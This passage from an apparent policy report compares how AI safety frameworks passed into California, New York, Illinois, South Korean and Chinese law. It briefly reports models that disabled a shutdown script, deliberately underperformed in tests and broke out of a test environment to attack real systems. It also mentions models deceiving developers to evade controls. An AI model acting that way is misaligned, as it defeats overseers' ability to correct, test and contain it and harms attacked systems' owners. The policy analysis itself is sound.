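California supplied most of the content of the New York and Illinois frameworks, so "inspiration" is too weak a term for the degree of policy transfer. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois", which is true in the ordinary sense of the word.

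The word is also inaccurate about part of the sequence, because New York's legislature passed the first version of its bill in June, before SB 53 became law. SB 53 as enacted therefore cannot have prompted New York to act, though it did change what New York enacted. An earlier draft of SB 53 might have had some influence on the June bill, but the bill's wording shows more sign of SB 1047.

Michigan and Massachusetts are considering similar bills, which CSIS includes in what it calls an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. If later states copy SB 53 as closely as New York did, the number of laws will be higher than the number of legislatures that independently judged the approach to be a good one.

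### Should companies write their own standards?

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and then requires the developer to follow them. Critics object that companies should not write the standards they have to meet. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test. Both states also ask developers how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the same companies largely establish.

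SB 53 also lets a developer lower its standards without official approval, though it must publish any materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its broad promise to pause with a much narrower one.

Singer and colleagues defend the approach as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. AI develops so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law lets them design the safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Singer and colleagues accept that further policy should follow SB 53, and want California to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation.

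Some of the people involved in the Carnegie study now have a stake in the question. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't make the argument wrong, and the study discloses all three in its list of authors.

The defence is a convincing reason not to write detailed technical tests into a statute, but it supports SB 53 in its original form less well, because the law relied much more on trust than on verification. Developers must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, must report serious incidents, and must send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it gives no regulator the power to test a model or reject a weak framework. Outside auditors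 can check whether a company did what it promised, but their audits don't settle who should decide how much it has to promise.

OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the foundation for a de facto national standard, under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The name refers to states setting a standard that the whole country ends up following. OpenAI already had a framework, so the publishing duty adds little work, and matching laws would spare it from preparing different documents for each state. Its support is good evidence that it wants the common core to spread, but not that it wrote any of the text or would accept the stricter duties that individual states have added.

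### California reconsiders

By September 2026, after the summer's attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models, Newsom was reconsidering some of the ideas in the bill he had vetoed. On 18 September, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked how to require outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' frameworks, and an emergency "kill switch". He also wanted companies to report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

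SB 53's definition of an incident helps explain that last request. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could therefore hack another company without triggering a report. New York's June bill would probably have covered the summer's attacks, because its definition included unrequested autonomous behaviour that showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped that definition when it copied California's, which California now wants to widen.

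The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

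The legislature has yet to act on these proposals. If it adopted the baseline standards, California would no longer leave the choice of safety level entirely to developers, which is the feature that SB 53 took most directly from company policy. New York and Illinois, which copied California's model, would then have to amend their own laws to keep the three aligned.

When he announced the recommendations, Newsom accused the federal government of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Much of SB 53 also leaves regulation to the companies. The main difference is that California can sue a company that breaks its own framework, whereas the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

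The three state laws also provide for future federal rules, but differ in how much of the state law those rules could replace. California and New York let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of state ones if the state finds the federal rules at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would let federal rules replace its entire Act, but only if they also required independent audits equivalent to its own.

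## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its compute threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to manage the risks of very advanced AI trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure, and the Korean government has said it took the American standard into account. The government did not adopt the capability thresholds or halt conditions in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, even though a Korean company had already published its own framework.

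### An industrial policy with three sets of duties

The Assembly made the Act by merging nineteen bills, and much of it is industrial policy. The English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has 46 articles, 17 of which promote the industry through support for training data, data centres, start-ups and small companies. Only Articles 31 to 36 mainly concern what companies must do. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports lawmakers' claim that 80–90% of the Act promotes AI instead of restricting it. That is true only if promotion includes everything that isn't a duty, such as the articles on committees and definitions.

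The duties fall into three tracks:

- *Transparency*: companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label realistic generated content such as deepfakes.
- *High-impact AI*: operators in sensitive fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending must manage risks, explain results, protect users and keep people in control.
- *Safety*: Article 32 covers the largest and most advanced systems, which the government calls "high-performance" AI.

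A hospital system built on a very large model could fall under all three.

### What Article 32 requires

The Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the Ministry of Science and ICT drafted in 2025. A safety notice then sets out how companies must comply. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes three conditions, all of which an AI must meet:

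- Its training took 10²⁶ FLOP or more in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It poses a risk of widespread and significant effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of such AI throughout its life cycle. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister.

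The ministry may have narrowed the scope during drafting. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, describes duties for systems above 10²⁶ FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". If this summary is accurate, the drafts would have let the government cover a dangerous model trained with less computation, which the three conditions that BSA describes do not allow.

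Draft guidelines from the same package offer three ways to measure computation: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. A common theoretical estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would require about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the threshold. With 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 59 days.

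Lee and the English version of the ministry's announcement both mistakenly describe the threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*. The rule concerns the total number of operations, not the computer's speed, and no existing computer comes close to 10²⁶ operations per second.

Under the draft notice that BSA commented on in August 2026, data preparation and fine-tuning also count towards the total. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company adds 6 × 10²⁴ by fine-tuning it, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶. If the change is a "substantial modification" and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company takes on all the duties. BSA objects that this company would have to assess risks from the original training, which it cannot inspect. The objection is reasonable, but the problem would affect few companies, since fine-tuning on this scale would take about 4 million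 hours of chip time at the speed above.

The reporting duties became more detailed between the two drafts. In September 2025, the ministry proposed reports within three months of confirmation, within one month of a material change or new risk, and every year after that. Companies would have had seven days to report a serious incident. The 2026 draft divides incident reporting into three stages:

| Report | Deadline |
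| --- | --- |
| Notice that an incident has occurred | 24 hours after the company becomes aware of it |
| Initial response | 7 days after the first report |
| Cause, scale of harm, follow-up measures and plan to prevent a repeat | 15 days after the first report |

BSA calls the deadlines too short and the definition of an incident too vague. The draft defines an incident partly as a case in which a risk to life, body or fundamental rights "is actually realized". Property and freedom of occupation are fundamental rights under the Korean constitution, so an inaccurate answer that led to someone losing a job might qualify. BSA's members have an interest in lighter reporting requirements, but they are right that companies need to know what to report.

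### Where the number came from

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about their plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

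The EU set the compute threshold in its AI Act at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. California used 10²⁶ in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and again in SB 53.

| Text | Threshold | Other conditions | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10²⁶ | None | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ | None, but a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
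| SB 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue of over $500 million for most duties | A published framework that the developer must follow |
| Korean decree, 2026 | 10²⁶ or more | Most advanced technology, and a widespread and significant risk | Risk management, with results submitted to the minister |

The Ministry of Science and ICT explained the threshold in *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an announcement from 12 November. The ministry says it considered advances in AI and overseas trends "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". An attachment lists the EU's and California's figures side by side, so the ministry knew about both when it chose the American one.

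The ministry's American source is less clear. The September draft already contained 10²⁶, three weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the day before Korea promulgated its Act, so in early September no American law in force used this threshold for AI developers. The ministry must have taken the figure from the revoked order, from a state bill, or from someone who had repeated one of them. By November it could cite California's law, which was a more respectable precedent than the revoked order.

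A shared threshold of 10²⁶ is much better evidence of borrowing than a shared phrase such as "risk assessment", which nearly any AI safety law would contain. To illustrate with invented probabilities, if 90% of laws borrowed from an American text kept 10²⁶, and a government choosing for itself were equally likely to pick 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, then finding 10²⁶ would multiply the odds of borrowing by 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6.

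The 10²⁶ threshold helps distinguish between two possible sources, which the term "risk assessment" cannot do, because a drafter working from the EU's Act would probably have written 10²⁵. The match isn't proof, since drafters could have chosen a round number independently, but the ministry's statement removes most of the remaining doubt. If Korea had also kept the lower threshold for biological models, the text of its law alone would have been nearly conclusive.

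Matching numbers can be misleading evidence of policy transfer when the rules use them for different purposes. Korean, Californian and EU incident rules all set a 15-day deadline, but it applies to the first report in California and the EU and to the final report in Korea. Korea's 24-hour deadline could come from domestic law, because its network security rules already gave companies 24 hours to report a hack.

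The government may have preferred the American figure of 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ because it covers fewer models. In the same announcement, the ministry says it focused on "promoting rather than regulating" and kept requirements to the minimum. This would explain why it chose the higher threshold, but it doesn't show where the ministry got the figure.

### Capability thresholds and halt conditions

The table compares Article 32 and the rules under it with the developers' frameworks.

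| Part | Korean rules | Change from developers' frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | None, only risks to life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Dropped |
| Trigger level | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the two other conditions | Replaced |
| Test | Risk identification and assessment throughout the life cycle | Altered: broader and less specific |
| Tied safeguard | Risk reduction, with no measures fixed in advance | Altered: weaker |
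| Halt condition | No commitment to stop if safeguards are not ready | Dropped |
| Who sets the level | The government, by decree | Replaced |
| Who checks | The Ministry of Science and ICT | Replaced |

The Korean government borrowed a single number and left out capability thresholds, the part of the frameworks that needs testing and expert judgement. This fits well with Wolman's point that simple policies spread more readily than complex ones. The condition about widespread and significant risk comes closest to a capability threshold, but it does not describe anything a model can do, and two companies could easily disagree about whether the same model met it.

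Two measures partly substitute for a halt condition. Under the September drafts, companies would be expected to "stop or roll back problematic releases as needed" when handling incidents, according to Baker Botts. The ministry can also issue suspension or corrective orders, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Neither measure commits a company to stop when a model becomes too capable, before it causes harm.

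Korean officials have shown little interest in such a promise. When the Act took effect, a deputy minister said its goal was "not to stop AI development through regulation" (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, preferred responsible development to controlling its pace.

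Article 32 also does not adopt the developers' practice of publishing a framework. Companies submit their results to the minister instead. The closest Korean equivalent is the requirement that operators on the high-impact track post the main contents of their risk management plans online, except for trade secrets. A bank that uses AI to screen loans could therefore have to publish more about its risk management than the developer of a frontier model.

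### Does the law cover any model?

In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria of Article 32. It was probably right about Korean models, since Schwab and colleagues found no Korean model above 10²⁶ operations even six months later.

It is harder to accept for foreign models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training compute, had estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the government may have been waiting for confirmation. It may also have decided that large models did not meet the other two conditions, but that would be difficult to argue now that OpenAI has rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale. Astra should qualify if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is likely.

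Being covered has few consequences so far. During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies except in cases of serious harm, such as loss of life. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order, and by at most 30 million won (about $20,000). For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, which is large enough to need a representative in Korea, the maximum fine would be 0.003% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

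Industry groups had wanted a lighter law. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls the compute threshold "blunt" and says the Act should judge how AI systems perform instead of burdening firms with reporting. The first complaint has some merit, because training computation is only a rough guide to danger. The two additional conditions already let the government leave out a large model that it considers harmless, but they do not let it include a dangerous model below the threshold. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted.

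The threshold may not last. A working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is expected to consider whether total computation is still a suitable criterion. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that members of the National Assembly also introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One bill would let the state designate models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors, who seem to give little weight to Article 32, argue that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and inadequate safety management for high-risk models.

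### Naver and the safety institute

Korean lawmakers had a domestic example of a frontier safety framework. Naver, which runs the country's most popular search engine, signed the Seoul commitments and published its framework in June 2024, six months before the Act passed. Naver aims to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Both figures also appear in Anthropic's first policy, so Naver may have borrowed from it.

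Naver is also connected to the government through Ha Jung-woo, who led Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and joined the presidential office in June 2025, three months before the ministry released its first draft decree. In August 2026, Ha was the new vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push*). But Article 32 shows no clear trace of Naver's framework. It has no three-month testing schedule, and the 10²⁶ threshold is an absolute level, whereas Naver's sixfold increase is relative to earlier systems. Naver may have made the general idea of managing frontier risks more familiar, but it is an unlikely source for the threshold.

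Government researchers are a more plausible route. Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), too late to have much influence on the Act but early enough to help with the decree and guidelines. A report by 유, 노 and colleagues at the government's software policy institute had already discussed the American executive order. Two of its four authors later moved to the safety institute, where they helped write *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*. They could have told the ministry about the American approach, though there is no record that they recommended the threshold.

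ETRI also knew about the concepts that Korea left out. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024) is a survey comparing Korean and foreign experts' views of practices such as dangerous-capability evaluations and pausing the training of dangerous models. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely reason for the missing capability thresholds. The drafters may have found them too complicated, or too restrictive for an industry they wanted to promote. The survey also describes a sequence in which companies try out practices, the best ones enter government guidelines and standards, and legislators then put them into law. Article 32 did not follow that sequence, because its most specific element came from another government.

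### Did Korea simply follow Brussels?

*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes the law as following the example of the EU and Colorado AI Acts. That description fits the high-impact track, which, like the EU's rules for high-risk AI, covers fields such as education, hiring, credit and biometric identification, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. The ministry also notes that the EU's Act, like Korea's, exempts national security.

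The description works less well for the rest of the Act. Korea set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and a far lower maximum fine. The Act has no article dedicated to banned uses of AI, while the EU prohibits several. Korea also put industrial support and safety duties into a single law. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) divides AI laws into a European type that emphasises rights and an American type that promotes industry. On this view, Korea mixed the two but leaned towards promotion.

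Some accounts instead exaggerate how much Korea's law differs from those elsewhere. The EU and Korea both set technical thresholds, though Jie contrasts Korea's thresholds with the EU's regulation of particular uses. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk began in August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before Korea's, although Korean officials called their own safety duties for frontier AI a world first.

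Both the Act as a whole and its compute threshold are *hybrids*. The Korean government copied the threshold's number, but added two conditions that can exclude a model above it and attached different duties. Capability thresholds and halt conditions were not transferred.

Although the number is American, the rest of Article 32 could still come from Article 55 of the EU's Act, as a defender of the Brussels account might argue. The EU's law was in force four months before Korea's Assembly voted, and both articles require developers of the largest models to assess risks, reduce them and deal with serious incidents. However, the same steps appear in the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and in ordinary safety management. The ministry's September drafts refer to NIST's framework, the EU's Act and Korean industry standards, so they do not point to a single source. The nineteen original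 bills could help settle the matter. If the first one with a compute-based safety duty cited Article 55 or used the EU's figure, that would suggest that Article 32 began as a European provision and that the ministry added the American number later.

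## Chinese frameworks, commitments and emergency plans

China's clearest borrowing from frontier AI safety frameworks is in a research proposal from Shanghai, which keeps the capability threshold almost unchanged. The Chinese government now worries about many of the same severe risks as the AI companies, but it mostly manages them through its own emergency law, content regulation and risk grades.

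The main Chinese texts differ a great deal in authority:

| Class | Text | Date | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised in September 2025 and September 2026 | Non-binding guidance |
| State | National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Plan for government bodies |
| State | Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | Draft in December 2024, final in September 2025 | Practice guidance |
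| Industry | AI Safety Commitments | December 2024, updated in July 2025 | Voluntary pledge |
| Research | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Proposal for developers to adopt |

The state texts differ from the other non-binding texts because regulators may still draw on them when they write standards and supervise products. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote the governance framework and the emergency guidelines. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the first framework only four months after publishing it. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), a legal scholar describes the latest version as a benchmark that regulators may follow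 when they supervise products. A company that ignored the framework could face the same demands in a standard a year later.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. On the cover of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 translates the word as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Zhang and colleagues call China's national standard for generative AI services "Basic Security Requirements", but the English edition of the same standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has "Basic Safety Requirements".

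In AI companies' frameworks, "safety" usually concerns the harm a model could do, while "security" often means protecting the model from theft. TC260's list of *anquan* risks covers both, as well as biased algorithms and inaccurate personal information. It also includes other countries' export controls on chips and software, under a chapter heading that the official English version translates as "Inherent safety risks of AI". Comparing headings alone would therefore greatly overstate TC260's agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI. The same ambiguity weakened Guo and Zhang's measurement of what "safety" means in Chinese policy.

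"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) causes similar trouble. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. In ordinary Chinese, it can mean that something no longer follows rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. In 2026, TC260 uses it for both AI agents that escape human control and a single robot that malfunctions in an automated warehouse. The 2025 version also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge about weapons, which is a risk of human misuse.

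Official translations don't solve the problem, because TC260 translates one Chinese word, *yansheng* (衍生), as "secondary" in one heading of the 2026 framework and "derivative" in another. The coding below is therefore based on the harm a passage describes and the cause of that harm, not on whether it uses *anquan* or *shikong*. Some passages don't give enough detail even for that. For example, the national emergency plan lists AI *anquan* incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". Such an incident could be an escaped model or a very large data leak.

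### Links with foreign researchers

Chinese experts had many opportunities to learn about frontier safety frameworks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023. Its founders were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), and the fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. After the 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The signatories included Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. TC260 published its draft emergency guidelines three months later.

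The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes another route. After the Bletchley summit, an internationally connected group of Chinese experts created a body that could discuss frontier risks with foreign governments and still fit Chinese politics. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that Chinese institutions launched this body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the French summit in February 2025. Five months later, the association convened the session at which Chinese companies updated their safety commitments. Its founders closely fit Acharya's description of credible local advocates.

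Chinese and foreign researchers have written some documents together. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the proposal probably had little political support.

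The same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety. According to Zhang and colleagues, the report refers to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, Britain and major AI developers. These references are direct evidence that an official Chinese institute knew about company practice by late 2025, but much weaker evidence of borrowing, because CAICT set its priorities quite differently.

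CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gives loss of control over very advanced AI "medium-low" priority because the harm would be extreme but is unlikely soon. The developers' conditional promises don't require this calculation, because people can agree on what to do about a dangerous model while disagreeing about how soon it will arrive. CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but its ranking gives no reason to set a threshold now.

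CAICT also has its own work to draw on. In a January 2026 report, it traces its approach to a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 AI safety framework, both older than any of the developers' frameworks.

CAICT's testing is closer to foreign practice. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two of them high-risk. In a test similar to the "novice" tests that companies use for biology, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. However, neither Concordia AI nor Zhang and colleagues mention any restriction on the two high-risk models. CAICT observes that Chinese and foreign benchmarks overlap in method, but that foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with domestic laws and values.

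### The texts on the grid

The table compares four of the Chinese texts with the developers' frameworks. The column for the governance framework combines the 2025 and 2026 versions.

| Part | Governance framework | Emergency guidelines | Company commitments | Shanghai framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | Altered: weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many other risks | Replaced: types of incident | Altered: misuse in "frontier fields", from July 2025 | Kept: cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control |
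| Trigger level | Replaced: five grades of risk | Replaced: four grades of incident | Dropped | Kept: yellow and red lines |
| Test | Altered: a general system of safety assessment | Replaced: real-time monitoring | Altered: assessment and red teaming, with no list of dangerous capabilities | Kept: assessments with named benchmarks |
| Tied safeguard | Altered: measures matched to the type and grade of risk | Replaced: containment after an incident | Altered: "timely measures" against risks found | Kept: more protection and oversight near a yellow line |
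| Halt condition | Replaced: emergency "circuit breakers" | Replaced: suspension of a service after an incident | Dropped | Altered: crossing a red line can restrict development or release |
| Who sets the level | Replaced: TC260, with sector regulators | Replaced: TC260 | Dropped | Replaced: the researchers |
| Who checks | Replaced: companies, third parties and regulators | Replaced: regulators, through incident reports | Unclear | Unclear |

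### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's first version, in September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use. It already warned that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from people, as China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) notes. The 2025 version added wider social effects, such as lost jobs, and a more detailed discussion of catastrophic risks. The 2026 version, published on 14 September, discusses AI agents much more.

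The five grades of risk, introduced in 2025, run from low to extremely serious. TC260 bases them on three factors: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The grades resemble capability thresholds in that the 2026 text calls for grading a risk and then matching the response to it, but they also depend on how the AI is used. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a briefing for European standards bodies, adds that a national standard on grading AI *applications* is to follow. If a hospital and a toy company used the same model, the hospital's system could receive a much higher grade because a mistake might kill a patient. Under a developer's framework, the model would receive one assessment of its dangerous abilities, whoever the customers were.

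The safeguards also work differently. In 2025, TC260 recommended that developers exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training to keep weapons knowledge away from terrorists. This measure applies from the start and needs no threshold. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls, which stop a system that is already running, whereas a developer's halt condition is meant to apply earlier.

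TC260 acknowledges mostly Chinese sources. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states in the introduction that its purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) and the 2026 preface describe the drafters as Chinese research bodies and companies working under the CAC's guidance. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors in 2025.

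The clearest match in wording is also domestic. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute. He then gave three aims: strengthening the line of *anquan*, preventing abuse and malicious use, and a third that begins with "ensure". Two months later, TC260's fifth principle listed the same four systems and three aims in the same order. Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and although some orders are more natural than others, coincidence is very unlikely. TC260 either followed the speech or used the same official formula, three parts of which Xi had already used in April 2025.

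Foreign influence is easier to see in the framework's examples. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed in tests and broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It attributes these cases to "industry reports" without naming a company. The last case closely resembles the attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. TC260 seems to have drawn a negative lesson from the companies' failures within a few months, but there is no sign that it adopted their method for preventing them.

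One expert told China Daily that the 2025 version was "further aligning with international norms", citing trustworthy AI and AI for good, which are very general ideas. On this evidence, the catastrophic risks in the governance framework are probably a case of *inspiration*, because foreign research and incidents put them on the agenda but did not supply the response. The grades have a Chinese precedent in "classified and graded regulation", which Xue Lan and two colleagues proposed for AI. The EU's AI Act, which also sorts AI by risk, may have influenced the grades too, but that influence would not have come from the companies. The capability threshold itself was not transferred.

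### Emergency law and content rules

The emergency guidelines owe even less to company frameworks. China has run a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, and its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

TC260 applied the same phases to generative AI. It also kept the four grades of severity, from "especially major" to "general", that Chinese law uses for natural disasters and accidents. The highest grade includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds TC260's guidelines very close to existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. The guidelines briefly mention cyberattacks that use AI, but not biological weapons or loss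 of control.

The guidelines and the developers' frameworks both prescribe a response for a stated level, but the Chinese level describes damage from an incident, while the company's level describes what a model can do before anyone has been harmed. A coder who overlooks this difference might record a match. The similarities are a case of *independent convergence*, because the matching parts existed in Chinese law long before 2023. The Venice statement can at most have encouraged TC260 to extend them to AI.

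Testing before release also has a domestic origin. China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published its first policy. They require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment. The national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, including illegal content, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. Zhang and colleagues see its numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards. That use of the term is too broad, because the marks mainly measure whether a model's answers are acceptable, and a model could pass them all and still be very capable at hacking.

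An earlier draft is harder to explain by domestic practice alone. In February 2024, TC260 proposed that providers pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. Self-replication was an unusual concern for a content regulator. METR and Anthropic had made it central to their policies five months earlier, and China had attended the Bletchley summit in between. The drafters probably took the idea from the international discussion, though not necessarily from either organisation. Zhang and colleagues say the final standard covers five broad areas, and these risks are not among them. If TC260 did borrow the idea, it apparently decided that it didn't belong in a compulsory test.

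### The companies' commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, to keep testing them through "red teaming, and alignment checks", and to deal with risks promptly. In July 2025, the signatories, five of them new, agreed to strengthen assessment of the misuse of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The English word "frontier" is weak evidence for that reading, however, because here it describes fields of activity rather than the most advanced models.

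The Seoul commitments are an obvious possible model for the Chinese commitments. Zhipu.ai had signed them seven months earlier, and MiniMax and 01.AI also joined. All three promised to publish a safety framework, but none has done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Chinese commitments leave out the requirement to publish a framework, the thresholds and the promise to halt. A company could therefore meet all of the Chinese commitments and still breach those it made at Seoul.

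The Chinese internet industry has used collective pledges since at least 2002, when companies signed one on self-discipline, so the format need not have come from abroad. The vocabulary of red teaming and alignment is more clearly foreign, but by 2024 it was normal among AI engineers everywhere. The most likely explanation is again *inspiration*, meaning that Seoul made it attractive for China to have its own pledge, while the content came from existing duties and general industry practice. Confirming this would require accounts from the alliance or the signatories. If they had never considered Seoul, independent convergence would be the better explanation.

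There is little evidence that the commitments changed what companies disclose. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but kept the results private. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), visitors to China's main AI conference conclude that the country's leading developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If so, voluntary commitments are unlikely to lead developers to set thresholds that no regulator has asked for.

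### Yellow lines and red lines

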